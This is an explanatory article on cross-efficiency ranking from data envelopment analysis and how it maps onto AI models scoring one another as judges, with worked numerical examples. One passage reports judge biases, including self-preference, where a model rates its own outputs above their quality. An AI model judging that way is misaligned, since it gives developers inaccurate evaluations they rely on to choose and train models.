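# Cross-efficiency as a template for AI models judging one another

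## What is cross-efficiency, and what does an AI judge do?

Cross-efficiency is a method from operations research, the field that applies mathematics to running organisations, for ranking comparable units such as schools, warehouses or research projects. The analyst finds the weights that give each unit its best score, scores every unit under its own weights and every other unit's, and averages the results. Developers of artificial intelligence have separately arrived at a similar arrangement. They ask language models, the systems behind chatbots, to score other language models' answers, and sometimes every model in a comparison takes a turn as judge.

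Both practices compare candidates on several criteria that have no agreed weights. One school may teach its pupils arithmetic but leave them disliking school, while another leaves them liking school but weak at arithmetic. Which school is better depends on how much arithmetic matters relative to attitude, and neither has a market price. Similarly, one AI model's answer may be accurate but hard to follow, while another's is clear but contains a small error. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to weight the criteria, and whoever chooses the weights largely determines the ranking.

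The obvious remedy is to use one set of weights for everybody, but somebody has to choose them, and people often disagree about what they should be. *Ranking Decision Making Units* (Ruiz and Sirvent, 2016), a survey of the cross-efficiency literature, does grant that common weights have the appeal of a fair and impartial evaluation.

### Giving each unit its best weights

Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978) took a different approach in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*. They wanted to evaluate public programmes, where prices give little help. Their example was Program Follow Through, a federally sponsored education programme in the United States. A school's outputs included arithmetic scores, pupils' results on psychological tests of attitudes, and physical skills, which an observer might check by watching children tread water. Its inputs ranged from teacher hours, which are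 easy to count, to the time given by parents and community leaders.

Their method, data envelopment analysis (DEA), doesn't require a single right set of weights. It scores each unit the analyst compares (a "decision-making unit" in the DEA literature) by dividing its weighted outputs by its weighted inputs. For each unit, a computer finds the weights that make its score as high as possible without giving any unit in the group a score above 1. A school scores 1 if there is at least one set of weights under which no other school beats it. Otherwise it scores below 1, and no other weights would have rated it higher relative to the group.

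The literature often speaks of units "choosing" their weights, which means that the analyst solves an optimisation problem once for each unit, without consulting the schools. The score is also relative, because it compares a school with the others in the data. Charnes and colleagues acknowledged that this is less satisfactory than comparing it with the best that anyone could possibly do. An engineer can sometimes calculate that standard, but an evaluator of schools usually cannot.

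Førsund (2015), in *Economic perspectives on DEA*, traces the idea to the economist Michael Farrell, who in 1957 measured how far a producer could shrink its inputs and still make the same output, taking the best observed practice as the standard. Farrell applied this to a single output. Førsund credits a group of agricultural economists at Berkeley with extending it to several outputs before 1978, but operations researchers took up the version by Charnes and colleagues. A later paper, *Evaluating Program and Managerial Efficiency*, applied DEA to Program Follow Through itself, again without fixing any weights in advance.

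Scoring each school with the weights that favor it most can leave several tied for first. Suppose three schools have equal staff and equal budgets. North has the best arithmetic results but poor ones on attitudes, South is the reverse, and East is a close second on both. North scores 1 if all the weight goes on arithmetic, and South does if it all goes on attitudes. East scores 1 if the weight is spread evenly, because the other two are then pulled down by their weak sides. All three schools therefore get a perfect score, so the scores can't be used to rank them. Adding criteria tends to make this worse, because each new one is another thing at which some school may be best.

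Wu, Sun and Liang (2021), in *Methods and applications of DEA cross-efficiency*, list ties first among the deficiencies of DEA, because every efficient unit gets the same perfect score. Their second complaint is that the most favourable weights may be wildly unrealistic. North's perfect score depends on giving attitudes no weight, which few parents would accept. Appa, Argyris and Williams (2006), in *A methodology for cross-evaluation in DEA*, call such weights "maverick", the field's usual term. Both problems arise because DEA scores each unit with the weights that favour it most. An analyst could rule out extreme weights, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as extreme, which brings back the disagreement that DEA was meant to avoid.

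### Peer appraisal

Sexton, Silkman and Hogan proposed a solution in 1986, in work that included an evaluation of nursing homes. They took the weights that DEA finds for each unit and also applied them to all the other units. A unit's score under its own weights is its self-appraisal, and its score under another unit's weights is a peer appraisal. A unit's cross-efficiency score is the average of all the scores it receives, and these averages determine the ranking.

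In the example, North's weights count only arithmetic, so they give East a high mark and South a low one. South's weights give North a low mark and East an equally high one. East's own weights give both specialists respectable marks. East has the highest average, which breaks the tie. The method rewards schools that do well under many different weights, so it suits an evaluator who wants all-rounders better than one who wants excellence at one thing.

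Doyle and Green (1994), in *Efficiency and cross-efficiency in DEA*, gave the procedure its usual interpretation as peer appraisal, in contrast to the self-appraisal of ordinary DEA. Ruiz and Sirvent report that Doyle and Green also described it in political terms, calling weights imposed from outside authoritarian and weights that each unit uses only for itself egoistic. They considered cross-efficiency, in which every unit's weights count towards every unit's score, more like a democratic process.

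The comparison is attractive, but there are reasons for caution. Averaging dilutes maverick weights without removing them, and some researchers prefer to exclude unreasonable weights from the start rather than hope they cancel out. Førsund lists cross-efficiency among the developments in DEA that may be of doubtful value. Several sets of weights often suit a unit equally well, so the ranking can depend on which set the software returns. Current software also lets the user decide whether a unit's score for itself counts toward its own average, and the package documented in *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025) includes it by default.

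People have used the method anyway. Oral, Kettani and Lang (1991), in *A Methodology for Collective Evaluation and Selection of Industrial R&D Projects*, applied a procedure of this kind to research projects in the Turkish iron and steel industry. They valued each project from the viewpoint of the others, without first imposing a uniform scheme, and looked for the greatest possible consensus on which projects to drop. One stated aim was to limit resentment in the organisations whose projects lost. Besides breaking ties, then, peer appraisal may help losers accept the result, because the winner's criteria were not the only ones that counted.

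Cross-efficiency has also been proposed for elections, though the literature offers no actual vote that used it. If voters rank the candidates, the winner can depend on how many points first and second places earn. In *Preference aggregation and DEA*, Llamazares and Peña (2008) give an example in which candidate A has seven first places and one second, B has four firsts and seven seconds, and C has three firsts and six seconds. If only first places count, A wins. If second places count as much as first places, B wins. DEA would give each candidate the most favourable points, but then A and B both reach the top score. In *Preference voting and project ranking using DEA and cross-evaluation*, Green, Doyle and Cook (1996) suggested that the candidates in effect rate one another as well, each using the points that most favour their own case.

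B wins the example under the version of that procedure in which candidates read the votes as harshly as they can for their rivals. Llamazares and Peña then move six second places from C to B and change nothing else. B now has more support than before, but A wins because the points that suit C best have changed. When C had six second places, those points counted second places as heavily as first places, which favoured B over A. Once C has only first places left, C does best if second places count for nothing, which favours A. This is a serious fault in an election method. In peer appraisal, the candidates are also the judges, so a change in one candidate's record can change the standard that everybody else has to meet.

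### Language models as judges

An AI judge is a language model used to score or compare the outputs of models. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The judge receives the original question, one or more answers and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria to apply, with or without stated weights. For factual questions, it may also receive a reference answer in case its own knowledge is unreliable.

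*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a simple sample prompt for an AI judge. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and instructs it to rate an answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning first and then a single whole number. The prompt doesn't specify how much each criterion should count, so the judge has to trade them off somehow. DEA computes the exchange rate between criteria explicitly, but here it is unstated. A judge's implicit weights are how much each criterion in fact counts towards its overall verdicts.

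Verdicts come in many forms, including the rankings and written critiques listed in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), but two forms dominate. In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer, as in the sample prompt. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how AI judges grade mathematical work, associates pairwise choices with collecting preferences, and pointwise scores with tasks that need an absolute standard, such as awarding partial credit to a student. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* points out that a pairwise judge is of little use when there is only one answer to grade, or when the evaluator needs a finer scale than better and worse.

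Developers need evaluation because they would otherwise learn about faults from their users. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams that work without it as stuck in a loop, catching problems only after release and causing new ones with each repair. An automatic check may be enough for a sum or a piece of code, but there is no such check for an essay, a summary or a piece of advice, and paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. An AI judge can mark a large test set without human annotators and give a reason for every mark. Researchers also use pairwise judging to train models on AI feedback, as *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes, so a judge's implicit weights may shape the next model.

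AI judges have known faults. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites earlier work on position bias, where the order of the options affects the verdict, and on verbosity bias, where their length does. Researchers usually test a judge by how closely its verdicts agree with people's. This test is useful only to the extent that those people agree with each other about what matters.

With a single judge, one model's implicit weights determine the whole ranking. Whoever picks the judge also picks the weights, probably without knowing what they are. This arrangement is "authoritarian" in Doyle and Green's terms, and it is hard to defend when the compared models are about as capable as the judge. Some developers therefore let the models judge one another, hoping that each judge's peculiarities will average out. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) presents such a system and calls its approach "democratic",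 the word Doyle and Green used for cross-efficiency three decades earlier.

A panel of AI models judging one another has two problems of its own. The first is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. The second is judge severity, which is how low a judge scores on average, regardless of which model it is judging. In DEA, by contrast, a unit's high score for itself is intended, and capping scores at 1 puts every set of weights on the same scale.

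Cross-efficiency resembles AI judging closely enough to take the comparison seriously, but the differences between them can make it misleading. When one school "appraises" another in DEA, an analyst applies known weights to known figures. An AI judge reads the answer itself and returns a verdict, and the weights behind that verdict have to be inferred. Can cross-efficiency, with its forty years of theory and its known weaknesses, still help organise the newer practice? If AI judges do weight the criteria differently, does that make the ranking of the models unstable?

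## How does cross-efficiency produce one ranking from many sets of weights?

Cross-efficiency starts with DEA's calculation of each unit's best weights, which takes only a little notation to write out. Suppose every unit in the cohort (the set of units under comparison) has figures for the same inputs and outputs. Call unit j's inputs x₁ⱼ, x₂ⱼ and so on, and its outputs y₁ⱼ, y₂ⱼ and so on. The unknowns are the weights: v₁, v₂, … for the inputs and u₁, u₂, … for the outputs. None of them may be negative. For unit i, the computer looks for the weights that maximise

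(u₁y₁ᵢ + u₂y₂ᵢ + …) / (v₁x₁ᵢ + v₂x₂ᵢ + …)

on condition that the same weights give no unit in the cohort a ratio above 1. With only one input and one output, the weights drop out, and a unit's score is its output per unit of input divided by the best such figure in the cohort. Charnes and colleagues showed that their formula then agrees with a definition from combustion engineering, where efficiency is the heat a device delivers divided by the most heat its fuel could have given.

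A ratio with unknowns above and below the line is awkward to maximise. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, though, because doubling all of them leaves every ratio as it was. The analyst can therefore fix the scale by requiring unit i's weighted inputs to add up to 1. The ratio then equals its top line, and the problem becomes:

- maximise u₁y₁ᵢ + u₂y₂ᵢ + …
- subject to v₁x₁ᵢ + v₂x₂ᵢ + … = 1
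- and u₁y₁ⱼ + u₂y₂ⱼ + … ≤ v₁x₁ⱼ + v₂x₂ⱼ + … for every unit j in the cohort.

Every expression is now a weighted sum, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Ruiz and Sirvent trace the conversion to work that Charnes and Cooper published in 1962, sixteen years before DEA. A cohort of n units needs n programmes, and each one yields a set of weights.

### The matrix of scores

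Let Eᵢⱼ be the score that unit i's weights give unit j. These scores form a square matrix with one row for each set of weights and one column for each unit. The diagonal holds each unit's score under its own weights, and the average of column j is unit j's cross-efficiency score.

Self-appraisals alone are a poor basis for a ranking because each uses different weights. Each row of the matrix, however, applies one set of weights to every unit. Ruiz and Sirvent argue that the column averages can therefore support a ranking, since every unit is scored with the same n sets of weights.

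A unit's score under a peer's weights cannot exceed its self-appraisal score. Unit i's weights give no unit a ratio above 1, so unit j could have used them too. Unit j's own weights give it the highest ratio of any it could have used, so Eᵢⱼ ≤ Eⱼⱼ.

As an illustration, take three AI models with one unit of input each and marks on two criteria, accuracy and clarity. Model A has 8 for both. Model B has 10 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and model C has 4 for accuracy and 10 for clarity. Because each has a single unit of input, the input weight is 1 and the constraints are the same for all three:

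- 8u₁ + 8u₂ ≤ 1 (from A)
- 10u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 1 (from B)
- 4u₁ + 10u₂ ≤ 1 (from C)

Weights of 1/16 on each criterion give A a score of 1. B reaches 1 with weights of 1/10 on accuracy and 0 on clarity, and C with the reverse. Other weights would also give each model a score of 1, but these produce the following matrix.

| Weights (accuracy, clarity) | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
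| A's (1/16, 1/16) | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| B's (1/10, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C's (0, 1/10) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Column average | 0.867 | 0.758 | 0.758 |

DEA alone leaves the three models tied at 1. The cross-efficiency averages put A first and B and C equal second, as expected from the symmetry of their marks. Excluding self-appraisals lowers the averages to 0.8 for A and 0.6375 for B and C, but the order stays the same. Excluding them never changes the order among units with a self-appraisal of 1, because each loses the same amount from its total. A unit with a lower self-appraisal loses less, so it can overtake one of these units.

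An ordinary DEA score has a physical meaning. A unit that scores 0.8 could produce the same outputs with 80% of its inputs, judging by the best practice in the cohort. B's peer appraisal of 0.4 under C's weights has no such meaning, because no model here, and no mixture of them, could get 10 marks for accuracy from 0.4 units of input. Even B, the most accurate, would get only 4. Appa and colleagues pointed out this departure from DEA's usual assumptions but decided that it did not disqualify the method, because peers' weights are used for scoring and nobody has to treat the results as targets.

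The choice of the mean matters more. Appa and colleagues note that an analyst could take the median of each column instead, which in this example would reverse the ranking. A's median is 0.8, while B and C each have a median of 0.875. B's one bad score lowers its mean a lot, but its median would be the same even if that score were worse. So the claim that cross-efficiency favours all-rounders depends partly on how the analyst combines the scores.

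Wu and colleagues object instead that the averages are not Pareto optimal, meaning that different weights could raise some units' scores without lowering any others. For the three models, A's weights alone would give scores of 1, 0.875 and 0.875, each higher than the corresponding average. The order stays the same, so the objection here concerns only whether the units would accept their scores.

### The hidden common weights

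Anderson, Hollingsworth and Inman (2001) proved in *The Fixed Weighting Nature of a Cross-Evaluation Model* that when there is only one input, cross-efficiency amounts to scoring every unit with one fixed set of weights, even though the matrix appears to reflect every unit's own choice of weights.

The proof takes a few lines. With a single input, unit i's weights give unit j the score

Eᵢⱼ = (u₁ᵢy₁ⱼ + u₂ᵢy₂ⱼ + …) / (vᵢxⱼ).

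Divide each of unit i's output weights by its input weight, and call the results w₁ᵢ, w₂ᵢ and so on. The score becomes

Eᵢⱼ = (w₁ᵢy₁ⱼ + w₂ᵢy₂ⱼ + …) / xⱼ.

Now average over all the units i. Unit j's outputs and input are the same in every term, so only the weights need averaging:

cross-efficiency score of j = (W₁y₁ⱼ + W₂y₂ⱼ + …) / xⱼ,

where W₁ is the mean of everyone's w₁, W₂ the mean of everyone's w₂, and so on. Nothing about W₁ or W₂ depends on which unit is under evaluation.

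In the three-model example, the mean weight on accuracy is (1/16 + 1/10 + 0)/3, or 0.0542, and the mean weight on clarity is the same. A's marks add up to 16, so its score is 16 × 0.0542, or 0.867. B's and C's marks each add up to 14, so they each score 0.758. Because the two mean weights are equal, the ranking is the same as it would be from adding up each model's marks.

This undercuts the description of cross-efficiency as democratic, because with one input it also ends in common weights, although the units supply those weights themselves instead of having them imposed. Earlier writers had claimed that cross-efficiency keeps DEA's flexibility over weights. Anderson and colleagues call this claim both true and false, because the units together produce a set of weights without help from outside experts, but each unit is then scored with that set, whatever its own strengths.

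Wu and colleagues object that averaging breaks the link between scores and weights, so managers can't tell from a cross-efficiency score how to improve it. With one input, the hidden weights restore that link. An extra mark for either accuracy or clarity raises the score of any of the three models by about 0.054, as long as it doesn't change any model's best weights.

The proof requires self-appraisals to be included. If the analyst leaves them out, each unit is scored with the mean of the other units' weights, which differs from unit to unit. In this example, that mean gives more weight to the criterion on which each specialist is weaker. B, which is weaker on clarity, would be scored with the average of A's and C's weights, about 0.031 on accuracy and 0.081 on clarity. The reverse would be true for C.

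Anderson and colleagues checked their formula on six hypothetical units that Doyle and Green had used to demonstrate the method. Each has an input of 1 and two outputs. Where several sets of weights suited a unit equally well, they chose a set that gave the other units low scores. The six are labeled P, Q, R, X, Y and Z here to distinguish them from the three models above. The table scales each unit's weights so that the input weight is 1.

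| Unit | Output 1 | Output 2 | Weight on output 1 | Weight on output 2 | Self-appraisal | Cross-efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10.7 | 12.0 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| Q | 11.6 | 2.5 | 0.086 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| R | 2.8 | 12.8 | 0 | 0.078 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| X | 10.5 | 11.6 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.980 | 0.949 |
| Y | 10.1 | 11.8 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.980 | 0.947 |
| Z | 10.2 | 11.5 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.958 | 0.934 |

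The hidden weights are 0.03232 on the first output and 0.05257 on the second, and they reproduce the cross-efficiency scores almost to the last decimal place. (The paper's text gives the input a fixed weight of 6, but its derivation and figures both require 1.) The weight on the second output is more than 50% larger, though nobody decided that this output was more important. Four of the six units happen to score best with nearly all their weight on it, and only two with nearly all their weight on the first.

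Comparing the two weights is fair here because the outputs have similar ranges. In general, a weight's size depends on the output's unit of measurement. For example, counting an output in thousands multiplies its weight by a thousand but doesn't change any score.

The imbalance affects the two specialists most. Q's outputs add up to 14.1 and R's to 15.6, so equal weights would put R about 11% ahead, but the hidden weights put R about 51% ahead. Anderson and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether this is reasonable, but they worry that an analyst who doesn't know the weights exist will never check them. The average of many sets of weights can be unrealistic, even though supporters of cross-efficiency had recommended the method as a way to remove unrealistic weights without consulting experts.

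The table also shows that cross-efficiency can rank inefficient units above efficient ones, as well as break ties. X, Y and Z all have self-appraisals below 1, so they are inefficient under DEA, yet all three finish above Q and R, which are efficient. Under Z's own best weights, Z gets 0.958 while P and R get 1. A unit's self-appraisal is therefore an upper limit on the scores it gets under other units' weights (its column of the matrix), but not on the scores other units get under its weights (its row).

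### A newcomer can move the weights

The hidden weights are an average over the cohort, so they change when the cohort does. For example, a fourth model, D, could join the first three with 10 for accuracy and 3 for clarity. D has the same accuracy mark as B and one mark fewer for clarity, but it still gets a self-appraisal of 1 because its best weights ignore clarity. Charnes and colleagues anticipated such cases, and they do not call a unit "efficient" if it scores 1 but could still raise an output without lowering another or using more input.

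Two of the four sets of weights now count only accuracy. The hidden weights change from 0.054 on each criterion to 0.066 on accuracy and 0.041 on clarity. The averages become 0.850 for A, 0.819 for B, 0.778 for D and 0.669 for C. C had tied with B for second place and is now last, although neither model's marks have changed. It now ranks below D, which B equals or beats on everything.

Ruiz and Sirvent call this kind of change rank reversal. They advise reading a unit's rank as its position among the particular units in the sample. They note that other ranking methods share the problem, including the Borda–Kendall method of combining ranked preferences, and cite researchers who suspect that it may be a normal phenomenon. That is somewhat reassuring for an analyst comparing a fixed list of schools, but less so if somebody can decide which units enter, since adding near-copies of one unit adds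 near-copies of its weights.

### Several inputs and several outputs

The fixed-weight result depends on taking the input outside the average. With two inputs, the denominator of unit i's score for unit j is v₁ᵢx₁ⱼ + v₂ᵢx₂ⱼ, and no rescaling of the weights will separate unit i's weights from unit j's inputs for every unit at once.

In an invented example, workshops J and K each make one chair and one table. J uses one hour of labour and two hours of machine time, while K uses two hours of labour and one of machine time. J gets a score of 1 from weights that compare chairs with labour, and K gets 1 from weights that compare tables with machine time. Each workshop's cross-efficiency score is the average of its chairs per hour of labour and its tables per hour of machine time. One chair contributes 0.5 to J's average and one table 0.25, while for K a chair contributes 0.25 and a table 0.5. The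 relative weight of chairs and tables therefore depends on which workshop is being evaluated, so no single pair of output weights can replace the cross-efficiency matrix.

With several inputs and several outputs, the method keeps some of DEA's flexibility, but the analyst can no longer write down a single set of hidden weights and ask whether they make sense, as is possible with one input. The relative weights now vary with each unit's mix of inputs.

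The exception does not apply if every unit uses the same amount of each input. The denominator is then the same for all of them under any given weights, so the argument still holds. The three schools in the earlier example had equal staff and equal budgets, so East's win also came from a fixed set of weights. Anderson and colleagues add that the proof works for several inputs and a single output, provided the analyst inverts the score and averages the ratio of weighted inputs to output.

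They claim the result only for models with constant returns to scale, which treat a unit as equally efficient if it doubles all its inputs and outputs. Many DEA studies drop that assumption to avoid penalising units for their size. Appa and colleagues found that, without it, a peer's weights can give a unit a negative cross-efficiency score. The software package deaR offers an optional correction for this.

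### The maverick index

The matrix of scores can also help an analyst find maverick weights. Doyle and Green proposed a maverick index, which measures how far a unit's self-appraisal exceeds its average:

maverick index = (self-appraisal − average) / average.

For model A in the original cohort of three, this is (1 − 0.867)/0.867, or 0.15. For B it is (1 − 0.758)/0.758, or 0.32. B's score under its own weights gets less support from the other models' weights than A's does.

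These figures use the average that includes the self-appraisal, as Appa and colleagues do. Ashkiani (2019), in *Four Essays on Data Visualization and Anomaly Detection of Data Envelopment Analysis*, reports that Doyle and Green's original formula averages only the peer appraisals. Using that formula raises the index to 0.25 for A and 0.57 for B. Both versions always put the units in the same order, because each depends only on how a unit's self-appraisal compares with its peer average. The choice of version matters if an analyst wants a cut-off. Under one proposal, an efficient unit is a maverick if its index exceeds the cohort's mean by a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. Ashkiani objects that the multiple is arbitrary.

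Ashkiani's main criticism is that the index measures how unusual a unit is in its cohort, which isn't what its users think it measures. Most writers define a maverick as a unit that owes its high score to lopsided weights, with everything on one or two criteria. Some units can also reach the same best score with either lopsided or balanced weights, so calling the unit itself a maverick is misleading.

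The six-unit table shows this. Q and R are about equally lopsided, and each ignores one output completely. But Q's index is 0.98 and R's is 0.31, because most of the other units' weights favour the output at which R excels. An analyst who used the index to look for extreme specialists would find Q but might well miss R.

An unusual unit is a specialist only if most of the others are all-rounders, and in Ashkiani's experience, real data sets more often fall into several clusters with no clear majority. If most units are specialists, the maverick index can flag the wrong unit. In a cohort of model A and three copies of B, A has the higher index even though it is the balanced model, at 0.18 against 0.03 for each copy of B. A also loses first place, averaging 0.85 against their 0.97, because three of the four sets of weights count only accuracy.

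## When does the choice of weights change a cross-efficiency ranking?

The matrix for the three AI models used 1/16 on accuracy and 1/16 on clarity as A's best weights, but many other weights suit A equally well. A has 8 marks on each criterion, so it scores 1 whenever the two weights add up to 1/8. The only other requirement is that B and C not score above 1, which holds as long as neither weight exceeds 1/12. A therefore gets a perfect score with any accuracy weight from 1/24 to 1/12, provided the clarity weight brings the total to 1/8.

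A's self-appraisal is the same throughout that range, but the scores that A's weights give B and C can each vary from 0.75 to 1. In the averages below, only A's weights change.

| A's weights (accuracy, clarity) | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/12, 1/24) | 0.867 | 0.800 | 0.717 |
| (1/16, 1/16) | 0.867 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| (1/24, 1/12) | 0.867 | 0.717 | 0.800 |

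Second place goes to B, to C or to both, and nothing in the marks settles which.

The reason is easier to see on a chart with accuracy on the horizontal axis, clarity on the vertical axis, and the three models as points. Each pair of weights corresponds to a sloping line, and a model scores 1 if such a line can pass through it with no other model on the far side. A sits at a corner of the boundary formed by the best models, so the line through A can tilt, and each tilt is a different pair of weights. Balk, De Koster and colleagues (2017), in *An Evaluation of Cross-Efficiency Methods, Applied to Measuring Warehouse Performance*, point out that every efficient unit at a corner has infinitely many optimal weights. An inefficient unit, such as X, Y or Z in the six-unit table, usually has only one optimal set, because its line has to lie along an edge between two corners. The ambiguity therefore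 comes mostly from the efficient units, which are the ones DEA leaves tied.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes, stops at one end of the range of optimal weights and reports only that end. An analyst who used it on the three models would get either (1/12, 1/24) or (1/24, 1/12) for A, and would name B or C as runner-up without knowing that there had been a choice. The deaR package, however, stores these scores under the label "Arbitrary", next to versions that choose the weights by an explicit rule, according to *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR*.

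### Secondary goals

Such a rule is a secondary goal. The analyst first finds unit i's self-appraisal as usual, then searches among all the weights that achieve it for those that do best on a second objective. Sexton and colleagues already proposed this in 1986, and Doyle and Green made two versions popular. The aggressive goal looks for the weights that make the other units' scores as low as possible on average:

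minimise (Eᵢ₁ + Eᵢ₂ + … + Eᵢₙ − Eᵢᵢ) / (n − 1),

on condition that Eᵢᵢ stays at unit i's self-appraisal and no unit scores above 1. The benevolent goal maximises the same expression under the same conditions.

A neutral goal ignores the other units. Wu and colleagues describe one by Wang and Chin, from 2010, which makes each of unit i's own weighted outputs as large as possible. Raising one usually lowers another, so the calculation maximises the smallest:

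maximise the smallest of u₁y₁ᵢ, u₂y₂ᵢ, …, divided by (v₁x₁ᵢ + v₂x₂ᵢ + …),

again with unit i's self-appraisal held at its maximum. The idea is that every output should contribute something to the unit's score.

Model B scores 1 under any weights from (1/10, 0) to (1/12, 1/24). The aggressive goal leads to (1/10, 0), which gives A 0.8 and C 0.4. The benevolent and neutral goals both lead to (1/12, 1/24), which gives A 1 and C 0.75. Even then, clarity contributes only a sixth of B's score, and no weights could raise that share without lowering B's self-appraisal. A neutral goal can therefore only slightly even out the weights when the unit itself is lopsided.

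Model A's weights decide second place, but neither the aggressive nor the benevolent goal determines them. Under A's weights, B scores 10u₁ + 4u₂ and C scores 4u₁ + 10u₂. These add up to 14(u₁ + u₂), which is always 1.75 because u₁ + u₂ has to be 1/8, so every choice of weights meets both goals equally well. Only the neutral goal selects a single set, the even weights (1/16, 1/16), which leave B and C tied.

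Perfect symmetry like this is rare in real data, but near-symmetry also causes trouble. Suppose C's mark for clarity rises from 10 to 10.1. C was level with B and is now slightly better, yet the aggressive goal ranks it third. The total for B and C is now 1.75 + 0.1u₂, which is lowest when A's weights put as little as possible on clarity. The extra tenth of a mark is therefore enough to move A's weights to (1/12, 1/24), and the averages become 0.799 for B and 0.718 for C. The benevolent goal moves A's weights to the opposite end of their range and puts C second, with 0.918 against 0.839 for B.

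The two goals can also put different units first. *The DEA Game Cross-Efficiency Model and Its Nash Equilibrium* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with ten units, two inputs and three outputs. Unit 1 comes first under the benevolent goal and unit 8 under the aggressive one. Unit 5 falls from fourth to seventh when the goal changes from benevolent to aggressive, and unit 9 rises from seventh to fourth. In all, six of the ten units change rank.

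An aggressive goal might suit rivals for a fixed budget, while a benevolent goal might suit branches of the same firm. Appa and colleagues cite Green and colleagues, who found arguments for both goals when ranking research projects.

### Why a second goal may not be enough

Appa and colleagues object that a secondary goal can itself have several solutions, which again leaves the analyst with an arbitrary choice. Model A is a small example. Appa and colleagues also criticise how analysts usually carry out these goals. With several inputs, the average of the other units' scores is a sum of ratios with different denominators, which analysts long considered too hard to minimise. They therefore minimised substitutes. One is the other units' total weighted outputs minus their total weighted inputs. Another is the score of a single composite unit that pools all the other units.

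Using the composite unit as a stand-in for the other units can lead to the wrong weights. In a ten-unit example from Appa and colleagues, each unit makes one unit of output from two inputs. Unit 1 is efficient whether its weights count input 1 or input 2 double. The other nine units average 0.566 when input 1 counts double and 0.601 when input 2 does, so an aggressive analyst should count input 1 double. But the composite unit scores 0.486 when input 1 counts double and 0.474 when input 2 does, so minimizing its score leads the analyst to the more generous weights. If two of the ten units are removed, the composite unit scores 0.457 either way and gives no basis for choosing, although the true averages are 0.455 and 0.527.

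They also object that the aggressive goal favors maverick weights, which cross-efficiency was supposed to dilute, because ignoring a criterion is often the surest way to lower other units' scores. For example, the aggressive choice for B puts no weight on clarity, even though B could have kept its perfect score with some weight there.

Appa and colleagues therefore drop the secondary goal. They list every set of weights that corresponds to an edge of the frontier (the boundary formed by the best units) and average each unit's scores over the list. The three models give four sets: (1/10, 0), (1/12, 1/24), (1/24, 1/12) and (0, 1/10). A averages 0.9, and B and C average 0.788 each. The near-copy of B that put C last in the earlier example no longer affects the other models' scores, because it adds no edge to the frontier. An analyst can also remove unrealistic sets from the list before averaging.

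This removes the arbitrary choice, but the result is no longer peer appraisal in the original sense, because a set of weights counts once whether it suits one unit or fifty. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a set of weights should have more influence when it suits more units.

### A game between the units

Liang and colleagues kept the peers but changed the calculation. They had competitive settings in mind, such as departments bidding for the same research money, and treated each unit as a player in a game whose payoff is its score. A player may look for the weights that suit it best, provided they don't push another player's score below its current level. Nobody knows the right level in advance, so the calculation starts from a guess and repeats:

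1. Give each unit d a floor, αd, equal to its ordinary cross-efficiency score.
2. For every pair of units j and d, find the weights that maximise j's score while d scores at least αd and no unit scores above 1.
3. Average the n results for unit j. This average is j's new floor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the floors stop changing by more than a small tolerance.

Of the three models, A can reach 1 whichever one the floor protects. B can reach 1 when the floor protects A or B. When it protects C, B can reach at most 1.75 minus C's floor or 1, whichever is smaller. Starting from 0.758, B's successive scores are 0.997, 0.918, 0.944 and 0.935, and they settle at 0.9375. C's scores are the same. Both models also end at 0.9375 if the calculation starts from the lopsided averages of 0.800 and 0.717, so A's arbitrary choice of weights does not affect the result.

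Liang and colleagues proved in general that the scores overshoot and undershoot by less and less, and converge to the same values whichever set of traditional cross-efficiency scores they start from. In one five-unit example, a unit's starting score was 0.447, 0.474 or 0.585 depending on the secondary goal, and all three led to 0.638. They also proved that the final scores are a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

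The drawback is that a game score isn't an average of peer appraisals, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. B's score of 0.9375 comes from weights chosen to benefit B, subject to a minimum score for one other unit at a time, and C's score comes from weights chosen to benefit C. The game therefore no longer applies the same sets of weights to every unit and moves back towards self-appraisal.

The game version also does less to break ties. Liang and colleagues applied it to a vote in which 20 people each ranked four of six candidates. Green and colleagues had found that adding two hopeless candidates, each with a single third place, reversed the order of two leading ones, b and d. To reduce the effect, Green and colleagues proposed giving each candidate's weights influence in proportion to that candidate's overall rating. In the game version, b and d tie at 1 before the two candidates are added,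 and b leads by 1 to 0.970 afterwards. Liang and colleagues reasonably count this as no reversal, but the added candidates did break a tie for first place. Liang and colleagues don't claim that the game prevents reversals in general.

The practical difference was small for the Turkish research projects. There were 37 proposals and a budget of 1,000. The game scores and the earlier cross-efficiency scores each selected 17 projects, and the only difference between the two lists was that project 15 replaced project 29.

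### Ranking ranges

An analyst can also report the range of scores that the possible weights produce, without choosing among them. *A new DEA ranking system based on interval Cross Efficiency* (2014) uses the highest and lowest scores that one unit's optimal weights can give another. These scores are equal when the optimal weights are unique. For the three models, averaging the lowest and highest scores separately gives A an interval from 0.867 to 1, and B and C each an interval from 0.717 to 0.917.

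B never beats A, even though their score intervals overlap. B reaches 0.917 only if C's weights are (1/24, 1/12), and those weights give A a perfect score, which raises A's average to at least 0.933. The intervals don't show this because each unit's interval is calculated separately, while the same weights apply to all the units.

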